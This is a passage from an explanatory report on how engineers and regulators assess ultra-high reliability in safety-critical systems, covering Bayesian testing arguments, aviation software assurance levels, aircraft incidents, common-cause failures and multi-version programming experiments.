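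They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would in theory be enough to show that it meets their 10^-9 requirement. In practice, such systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers also have to check every answer.

### What a clean record is worth by itself

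The 3/r rule tests a claim about a rate, but a user may simply want to know how long the system is likely to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the rate, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

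t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 99 percent chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 0.1 percent chance of surviving another million. To have a 50 percent chance of surviving another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that such ignorance is unrealistic, so they also calculate how confident an observer would have to be before the test. Suppose the requirement is a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the system passes a 1,000-hour test without failing. In one of their examples, an observer who puts the chance at 50 percent after the test must have put it at 46 percent before. The test adds only four percentage points, so nearly all of the observer's final confidence comes from what they already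 believed.

### Starting from the belief that a design has no faults

Software, unlike hardware, can be free of dangerous faults, in which case it will never fail dangerously. If engineers are 90 percent confident that a program has no such faults, they can be at least 90 percent confident that it will run for any period without failing dangerously. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that such confidence alone would satisfy the verbal aircraft standard, under which a catastrophic failure is "not anticipated" in the life of the aircraft type, without anyone having to demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour.

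A 90 percent chance that a program is fault-free would not satisfy the public if, in the other 10 percent of cases, the program failed on one flight in a hundred. The 90 percent also applies to a single program. If an aircraft had ten such programs with independent faults, the chance that all ten were fault-free would be only 35 percent.

Engineers therefore combine the prior confidence with a record of failure-free operation. But they don't know how often the program would fail if it did have faults. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them avoid guessing this rate. They state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the most pessimistic answer to their question that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

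Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that a program is fault-free, and it has completed 1,000 test flights without failing. They want to know the probability that it will complete another 1,000.

1. A faulty program that failed often would probably have failed in the tests, and one that failed extremely rarely would probably survive the next 1,000 flights too. The worst case is in between, at about 7 failures in 10,000 flights. A program with that failure probability has a 49 percent chance of completing 1,000 flights.
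2. Before the tests, the probability that the program was faulty and would still pass was 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049. The probability that it was fault-free was 0.9.
3. Now that it has passed, the probability that it is fault-free is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.049), or about 95 percent.
4. The probability that it completes the next 1,000 flights is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.49, or about 97 percent.

An observer with no prior opinion would have given it only a 50 percent chance. If the engineers had started with 50 percent confidence that the program was fault-free, the result would have been 83 percent. The guarantee weakens over longer periods, to about 93 percent for the next 10,000 flights and eventually to the original 90 percent.

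*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this result to explain how regulators can approve aircraft software after perhaps 1,000 test flights when the aircraft type may make 10^8 or more. At first, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of operation with a small fleet. If nothing fails, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. This "bootstrapping" fits the way airlines introduce aircraft, but the early passenger flights are part of the test.

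### Stating a target rate instead

Engineers may have little reason to believe that a system that relies on machine learning has no faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts from confidence that the developers have met a target failure rate. In its example, a self-driving car has to match human drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The usual 3/r rule requires 275 million miles without a death. If engineers are already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million are enough. If they are only 10 percent confident, they need 476 million.

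The same formula applies to the aircraft limit of 10^-9 per hour. If engineers were already 90 percent confident that a system's failure rate was no higher than 10^-11 per hour, they would need about 750 million failure-free hours to be 95 percent confident that it met the limit. That is a quarter of the usual three billion hours, but it would still take about 86,000 years on one test rig. If they started out 95 percent confident, they would need no testing.

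A death during the test greatly increases the mileage required. To support a somewhat stricter claim after one death, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely. Software updates also require more test miles. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If engineers are 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version still needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the engineers' strong prior confidence applied only to the old version.

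Additional evidence from a system's old environment eventually stops raising confidence in its safety in a new one. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an autonomous vehicle has completed 200 driving scenarios without failure in a new environment. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old environment raises confidence in its safety from 84 to about 90 percent. Further scenarios from the old environment add almost nothing, because the prior beliefs limit how high that confidence can go.

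### The prior carries the burden

The obvious objection to these methods is that most of the confidence comes from the prior. For example, Zhao and colleagues point out that if engineers state only their confidence in a target rate, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than that target.

Evidence for the prior is also hard to get. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten ultra-reliable programs out of ten. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no earlier opinion should give the next program an 11/12 chance of being ultra-reliable, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that it won't be. This assumes that the eleventh program resembles the others and that the first ten were ultra-reliable, which no one could have confirmed by testing. Expert judgement is a weak substitute. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities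 well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates.

Choosing a prior because it seems pessimistic can lead to overconfidence. If engineers assume that any faulty program would fail every time it ran, one successful run would prove the program fault-free. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and particular evidence. It also reports that small departures from independence between successive trials can change the answer significantly. Poor records can also create false confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines safety monitors in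 self-driving cars. It finds that logs which count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when engineers try to use them cautiously.

The objection is correct, but it applies to any claim of ultra-high reliability, because testing alone can never support one. Conservative Bayesian inference has the advantage that engineers must state the belief they are relying on, so a regulator can challenge it. Most safety standards accept rigorous development in place of a measured failure rate, which depends on a similar belief, but they do not put a number on it.

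### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculated probability of 10^-9 is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the analysis is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

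Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 10^-9, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its analysis is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the analysis is sound adds about 10^-9 to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

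One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 × 10^-9 per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, over a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster.

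An error could as easily make an estimate of a moderate probability too high as too low, but an estimate of 10^-9 can be too high by at most 10^-9 and can be too low by far more. People often calculate tiny probabilities correctly, such as the odds of winning a lottery, but a lottery is simple and its operators can check the model against many draws.

The argument could also seem to make dropping a pencil a serious risk, since no one can be certain that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They accept that their own argument may be flawed. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that the report's estimate of 10^-9 should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is about 10^-7, a hundred times higher than the report's.

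A more serious weakness is the second one-in-a-thousand figure, the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest term to estimate. If it were one in a million, the total would be only 2 × 10^-9. A flawed argument can also reach a true conclusion. Five years after the New York collider started running, two researchers found a gap in its safety case, and their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below 10^-12 per year.

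Engineers can reduce the danger with a second safeguard that does not share the calculation's weaknesses, such as the ban on single catastrophic failures in aircraft. Testing can also help by indicating how high the failure rate could be if the analysis is flawed. Suppose an analysis gives a rate of 10^-9 per hour but has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the system has run for 300,000 hours without failing. The test supports a rate below 10^-5 per hour. If that limit holds, the average risk is at most about 10^-9 + 10^-3 × 10^-5, or 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour, which is 11 times the calculated figure.

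### The range that testing can support

The table below applies the 3/r rule to tests a manufacturer might run before a system enters service, assuming no failures occur.

| Test | Failure-free exposure | Rate supported at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One rig for a year | 8,760 hours | 3 × 10^-4 per hour |
| Ten rigs for a year | 87,600 hours | 3 × 10^-5 per hour |
| 100 rigs for three years | 2.6 million hours | 10^-6 per hour |
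| 30,000 realistic demands | 30,000 demands | 10^-4 per demand |
| One simulated demand a second for a year | 32 million demands | 10^-7 per demand |

For continuously operating systems, testing before service can therefore in practice show failure rates of about 10^-4 to 10^-5 per hour, or 10^-6 with an exceptionally large test program. Butler and Finelli call rates between 10^-3 and 10^-7 per hour "moderate" reliability, and consider testing infeasible below 10^-7. Only large fleets in service accumulate enough hours to check lower rates, and by then people are already exposed to the risk.

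Simulation can test systems that act on demand more extensively, because each trial may take only a fraction of a second. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the lowest failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on what evidence they can collect about it. They deny having set a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand, though other authors have often attributed one to them.

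They note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt is now about the test equipment and the method of judging each result. If the checking program overlooks a kind of failure, another billion trials will not reveal it. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand, and by 2011 the requirement for a proposed new British reactor was 10^-9.

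## How do the standards deal with software and design errors?

Aviation standards exclude software from the probability calculation. They grade each program by the severity of the worst failure condition it could contribute to, and the grade determines how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test it. The top grade, level A, is for programs that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, whose probability is limited to 10^-9 per flight hour. Nobody has measured whether level A software is reliable enough to meet that limit.

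### Does a program have a failure probability?

In a fault tree for a pair of flight computers, engineers enter a failure rate for the processors, taken from records of similar hardware. They normally enter nothing for the program because its errors are systematic, meaning that an error in one copy is in every copy from the day of release. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that measuring software safety as if failures were random is technically infeasible, and that trying to do so does not help anyone find the design problems behind the failures.

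But the conditions that trigger a software error can occur unpredictably, even though the program always responds to them in the same way. Suppose a program gives a wrong output whenever two unusual sensor readings coincide, which happens about once in ten million flight hours. The program then fails at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, and the crew could not tell the failure from a hardware fault with the same rate. The rate depends on the program's environment as well as its code, so the same program would fail more often in an aircraft with noisier sensors.

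On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report, at least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. One of the aircraft's three air data units had started sending brief false values, or spikes, for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To guard against spikes, the program in the flight control computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds after detecting one. If another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the program treated it as genuine. The program then pushed the nose down to correct a dangerously steep angle that did not exist.

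The same weakness was present throughout the A330 and A340 fleet, but the Bureau knew of no other pitch-down it had caused in more than 28 million flight hours. One event in 28 million hours suggests a rate of about 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10^-9 to 2 × 10^-7. The failure therefore had a probability, but engineers could not have looked it up before the accident, and afterwards could only narrow it to a range spanning a factor of about 200. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason not to rely on such estimates, but it does not show that the probability is meaningless.

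### From severity to a development assurance level

Under ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems, engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned. The worst effect determines the function's development assurance level, from A to E, which engineers use to derive a level for the software that performs the function. A program that could cause the loss of the aircraft is level A, while one that could only add slightly to the crew's work is level D.

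The software standard, DO-178C, then sets objectives for each level. An objective specifies what the developers must show, for example that the software requirements agree with the system requirements, but usually lets them choose the method. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which supplies software testing tools.

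| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives with independence | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

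"With independence" means that someone other than the author of an item must verify it (Ansys, *What is DO-178C?*). The largest increase is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. Going from B to A adds only two, although the permitted probability of the failure condition falls by a factor of 100. Level A differs from level B mainly in requiring independence for 12 more objectives and setting a stricter rule for test coverage.

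That rule is "modified condition/decision coverage". Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and either the pump is running or an operator has pressed a button. Tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that the rule also forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes any code that the requirements do not account for, because developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code.

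IEC 61508 relies more on named techniques. The software part of its 2010 edition rates each technique for each SIL, and the ratings become stricter as the SIL rises. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to justify the omission to the assessor.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that execute every statement | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
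| Tests that execute every branch | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal (mathematical) methods for requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

The coverage rules follow the same sequence as levels C, B and A in aviation. The two standards differ more in what a developer may claim after complying. Under IEC 61508, a developer who complies can claim the target failure measure, but DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate and that safety analysts cannot use software levels the way they use hardware failure rates. Even so, the table Rapita Systems published has a "failure rate" column with 10^-9 beside level A. That number is the limit for the failure condition, but a reader could easily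 mistake it for the software's reliability.

Leaving software out of the fault tree has the same effect on the total as giving it a failure probability of zero. The calculated 10^-9 is therefore complete only if development assurance has made the software's contribution negligible.

### What links level A to 10^-9?

The limits on failure conditions are rates, but the objectives of DO-178B, the 1992 version of the standard, are all about correctness, and higher levels just require more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

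Rushby's answer builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. It is that development assurance makes it more probable that a program is "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A correct program does what its written requirements specify, while a perfect one does what the requirements should have specified. For example, a program could pump fuel between tanks exactly as specified and still unbalance the aircraft. The probability of failure is then limited by

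P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically require tests to show that its probability of failure is below 10^-3 per demand. If they accepted that development assurance had reduced the chance of imperfection to one in ten, tests would only have to show 10^-2 for the same overall probability of failure, which takes about 300 failure-free demands instead of 3,000. Aviation instead assumes that an imperfect program will fail, so the chance of imperfection must be about 10^-9.

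Rushby doubts that level A achieves this. Software had contributed to several incidents and one accident with serious injuries, in programs that had run for far less than 10^9 hours. Rushby therefore put the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software at around 10^-7 per hour "or worse". Aircraft makers test complete systems extensively, which might hold the second term below 10^-3. The chance of imperfection would then be about 10^-4 instead of 10^-9. This rough calculation ignores the difference between failures per hour and failures per demand.

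Even Rushby's figure of 10^-4 for the probability that a level A program is imperfect may be optimistic. If a thousand such programs had flown and three had caused incidents, at least 3 in 1,000 would be imperfect, which is 30 times that figure. However, the incidents behind Rushby's 10^-7 were not catastrophes. The Qantas aircraft landed safely, and the incident's estimated rate of 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour would be acceptable for a failure condition in the "hazardous" class. The incidents show that aircraft software malfunctions more often than once in a billion hours, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it could destroy an aircraft.

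There is little direct evidence on how much the higher software levels reduce defects. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public data on the defect rate that level A achieves, or on whether it differs from the rates at other levels. The closest evidence Daniels cites is a 2003 study by Andy German, which used automated source code analysis and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. Not every code anomaly causes a dangerous failure, so the extra work for level A may still improve safety. To measure what each level adds, Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to level D, while a second would verify it to level C, then B, then A. The defects found at each stage would be counted.

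Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers to estimate, for example, how many of 100 programs that had met all seven objectives in one section of DO-178C would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. The answers would be opinions, but they would make explicit the belief that regulators already rely on.

Service records cannot settle the question either. According to Rushby's slides, *Explaining Certification*, 10^8 hours of operation by the Airbus A320 family can support a claimed catastrophic failure rate of about 10^-8 per hour, but no lower. Rushby remarks that it is almost easier to believe the software has no faults than to believe it has faults that appear less often than this.

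### Has software ever crashed an airliner?

Supporters of DO-178 often point out that no airliner has crashed because of software developed to the standard. Daniels wrote in 2014 that no accident that destroyed an aircraft in passenger service had been "ascribed to software failure", although more than 22,000 certified jets were flying. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes a similar claim and treats the aviation approach as proof that highly complex systems can have verifiable numerical safety limits.

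The claim is well supported for coding errors, where a program departs from its requirements. Rushby writes that, in incident reports and anecdotal evidence, essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming mistakes. The weak point is the step where developers turn system requirements written under ARP4754 into software requirements under DO-178.

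It is much weaker for wrong requirements. When a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software delayed the main braking systems because the conditions it used to recognize a landing were not yet met. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and burned, and two people died. Daniels lists this as a case where software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also cited the design, so the accident does not count as a software failure. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a flight control program did what its designers had specified, do not count either.

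More accurately, no known airliner crash resulted from code that departed from its requirements. This is still impressive, but DO-178 may not be the only reason for it. Rushby also mentions thorough accident investigation, slow changes in aircraft design, and a small number of experienced suppliers, and worries that outsourcing is eroding some of these advantages. Pilots have also prevented accidents. When a faulty air data unit upset a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

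The record does not support Levy and Perl's conclusion either. Aviation sets a numerical limit for the whole failure condition, but nobody verifies numerically that the software stays within its share of that limit.

### The 2025 A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control switched between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The autopilot corrected the movement and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries.

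Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle can cause what engineers call a single event upset, changing a stored bit in a computer without damaging the hardware. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, reports that Airbus had found a recent release of the ELAC software susceptible to such upsets. EASA also says that a software update introduced the susceptibility.

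EASA's emergency directive took effect on November 29, 2025, and required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short ferry flights without passengers. Operators of about 6,000 aircraft had to act, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). The fix replaced software version L104 with L103+. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, keeps this requirement and allows other approved versions. It says that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

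The evidence on the cause is preliminary. NTSB Reports' *Premium research interface* (2025), an unofficial copy of US accident records, lists "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor and describes the investigation as ongoing. A design problem could mean that the requirements overlooked this kind of corruption, or that the program failed to meet requirements that covered it. In the second case, this would be a serious incident caused by a coding error, the kind of error DO-178 has the best record of preventing.

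If the explanation is right, the case combines random and systematic failure. Particles strike at random, at a rate physicists can estimate, but the software's weakness was a systematic error in every aircraft with that version. A fault tree that included only hardware failure rates would not have shown the difference between L103+ and L104.

In the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, one participant found it astonishing that engineers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". The earlier version's years of service could be evidence for the new version's safety only if the developers had shown that the update left the protection against corrupted data intact.

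## What happens when failures assumed independent are not?

The real probability of losing every backup at once can be thousands or even millions of times higher than the calculated one. Fault trees reach figures such as 10^-9 by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures, which is valid only if one failure does not make another more likely. If redundant parts share even a small fraction of their failures, those shared failures account for most of the probability of losing all the parts at once.

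Suppose an aircraft has three channels, any one of which is enough, and each has a 10^-4 probability of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 10^-4 × 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-12. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three channels, the probability of losing them all is about 10^-2 × 10^-4 = 10^-6, a million times higher.

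| Number of channels | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if 1 failure in 100 is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| 2 | 10^-8 | 1.01 × 10^-6 |
| 3 | 10^-12 | 10^-6 |
| 4 | 10^-16 | 10^-6 |

If the channels fail independently, each extra channel makes a total failure 10,000 times less likely. With shared failures, the second channel makes it only about 100 times less likely, and the third and fourth add almost nothing. If the average flight lasts 2.5 hours, the resulting probability of 10^-6 per flight is 4 × 10^-7 per flight hour, or 400 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. To meet the limit, the channels could share no more than one failure in 40,000.

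Analysts can easily multiply probabilities without checking whether the failures share a cause. The military example in Smith's briefing on *MIL-STD-882E* multiplies a simulated failure probability of 2.5 × 10^-4 by a test result to get 1.3 × 10^-6, but the briefing does not discuss whether the two failures are independent. If the second failure always accompanied the first, the joint probability would be 2.5 × 10^-4, nearly 200 times higher.

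### The beta factor

Engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor, β. In the example above, β is 0.01. The beta-factor model divides a part's failure rate λ into an independent rate, (1 − β)λ, and a rate βλ at which a common cause disables all the redundant copies together. For n copies that each fail with probability p,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

The model is crude because it allows a failure to affect only one copy or all of them, whereas real causes sometimes disable two copies out of three. It also gives the same rate of shared failures for two copies as for ten. Some later models add correction factors for this.

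A shared failure needs both a root cause and a "coupling factor", something that exposes several parts to that cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of sand wearing out two similar valves in the same pipe. The sand is the root cause, and the shared pipe is the coupling factor. A systematic calibration error can also disable every sensor on a vessel. Engineers can reduce β by removing the root cause, for example with a sand filter, or by weakening the coupling, for example by mounting sensors on different sections of pipe.

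### Where beta values come from

Designers often take β from a checklist, because a plant that has not been built has no failure records. In a method published in 1987, experts weighted eight factors to produce a value between 0.01 and 30 percent. IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions about topics such as physical separation, staff training and testing. The answers give a β between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic units, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues note that a designer usually has to improve several answers to reach the next lower value, so better separation alone may not lower β.

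Field data suggest that the usual values are too low. Hauge and colleagues worked with staff at six oil and gas installations to review about 12,000 maintenance reports. They looked for dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a real demand, and counted how many belonged to an event with a shared cause.

| Equipment | Dangerous hidden failures | Of these, in shared events | β suggested from the review | β in the 2013 industry handbook |
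|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process sensors | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

All seven suggested values are above 10 percent, the highest that the IEC checklist can produce for such equipment.

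The difference can change a safety integrity level. The shutdown valve in the earlier overpressure example had an average probability of failure on demand of 8.8 × 10^-3. Suppose the plant installs two of these valves, either of which can stop the flow, and technicians test both once a year. If the valves fail independently, the pair has an average failure probability of about 1.0 × 10^-4. With the handbook's β of 5 percent, this rises to 5.3 × 10^-4, in the SIL 3 band. With the field value of 12 percent, it rises to 1.1 × 10^-3, in the SIL 2 band. Shared failures account for most of the total in both cases.

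Even with good records, β is uncertain. Among the level sensors in the review, 41 dangerous failures occurred singly and 13 occurred in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two sensors. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24 percent. Counting each shared event as if it had disabled only two sensors gives 13 percent. A third method, which accounts for the size of each redundant group, gives 18 percent. Hauge and colleagues had to assume that size, however, because the records did not show which sensors belonged together. The number of shared events also varied greatly among installations, and for some types of equipment, some installations had none.

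The nuclear industry has collected such data for longer but has a similar problem. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reports on a model that splits shared failures by cause, using records from 2006 to 2020 (EPRI, 2026). The records contain so few failures that the analysts' prior assumptions determine many of the model's parameters.

### How aircraft engineers check for independence

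The FAA counts failures not shown to be independent as a single failure. An aircraft design therefore does not comply if an unresolved common cause could lead to a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability. In the three-channel example, even an applicant who estimated β at 1 percent would have to find the shared cause and remove it or contain its effects.

The FAA describes three analyses for finding such causes:

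- **Zonal safety analysis** covers equipment that is close together. Engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone and consider whether a failure in one system could damage its neighbors. They also look at how installers might route or support wiring, and at likely maintenance errors.
- **Particular risk analysis** covers events from outside the systems concerned, such as fire, leaking fluid, lightning, a bird strike, a burst tire or fragments from a broken rotor. For each event, engineers work out everything it could damage at once or in sequence.
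- **Common mode analysis** tests the independence assumed in the fault tree. For each combination of failures whose probabilities they have multiplied, engineers look for a mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance that could produce all of them.

Two channels can also depend on the same service without being near each other. The FAA's list of common causes includes the loss of a power supply, a sensor that provides data to several systems, and a protective device that disconnects several components when they overheat.

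These analyses are mostly qualitative. They list shared causes and give a reason why each is impossible, harmless or sufficiently unlikely. The FAA allows independence to be assured or "deemed acceptable". The qualitative approach avoids relying on an uncertain β, but it depends on engineers thinking of the right causes.

### Three aircraft accidents and incidents

On May 5, 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the timeline in *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*. At 9:15 a.m., a warning light showed low oil pressure in one engine, and the crew shut that engine down and turned back. The other two engines then lost oil pressure. One stopped at 9:28 and the other at 9:33, which left the aircraft gliding. The crew restarted the first engine and landed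 safely in Miami.

Each engine had a magnetic plug in its oil system that collected metal particles, an early sign of wear. Mechanics regularly removed the plugs to inspect them. Before this flight, they had fitted all three engines with plugs that lacked rubber seals, and the oil leaked out. The engines were mechanically separate, but the same maintenance error affected all three.

The NTSB found that Eastern had had 12 earlier oil-loss incidents on this type of engine since September 1981. Eight led to the shutdown of one engine, and in three of those, mechanics had left out the seals. None of the eight shutdowns was a shared failure, but with so few events, β could still have been as high as 31 percent at 95 percent confidence. The records were more useful as a warning about the maintenance procedure than for estimating a failure rate. US rules for twin-engine airliners on long routes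 far from an airport now restrict identical maintenance on both engines during the same visit.

On July 19, 1989, a single engine failure disabled all three separate hydraulic systems on United Airlines Flight 232, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10. The tail engine's fan disk broke apart, and the damage drained the systems. The pilots could steer only by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. In the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa, 111 of the 296 people on board died. Investigators traced the broken disk to a fatigue crack that had grown from a manufacturing defect and that the airline's inspectors had missed.

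Multiplying three hydraulic failure rates in a fault tree would have given a tiny number, but the relevant probability was the chance of a disk breaking and throwing debris into the tail. Engineers use particular risk analysis to look for this kind of event. However, the FAA exempts uncontained engine rotor failures from the probability limits in section 25.1309 and covers them in separate engine rules.

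Both engines of British Airways Flight 38 lost power on January 17, 2008, as the Boeing 777 approached London's Heathrow Airport. It landed short of the runway, and all 152 people on board survived. British investigators concluded that ice had built up in the fuel system, come loose, and restricted the fuel flow to each engine at a heat exchanger. The two engines had the same design and used the same kind of fuel on the same cold flight. The certification requirements did not cover this hazard because nobody had recognized it, so a careful common mode analysis could easily have missed it.

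### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs that vote on the answer. The calculated benefit depends on the assumption that the teams' mistakes are independent.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

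The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million test cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, about 127 such cases would be expected. The discrepancy is greater for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, including two on which eight failed, when less than one such case would be expected under independence.

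Some pairs of programs usually failed together. One California program failed 97 times, and a particular Virginia program also failed on 94 of those occasions. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these tended to be subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points were in a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame.

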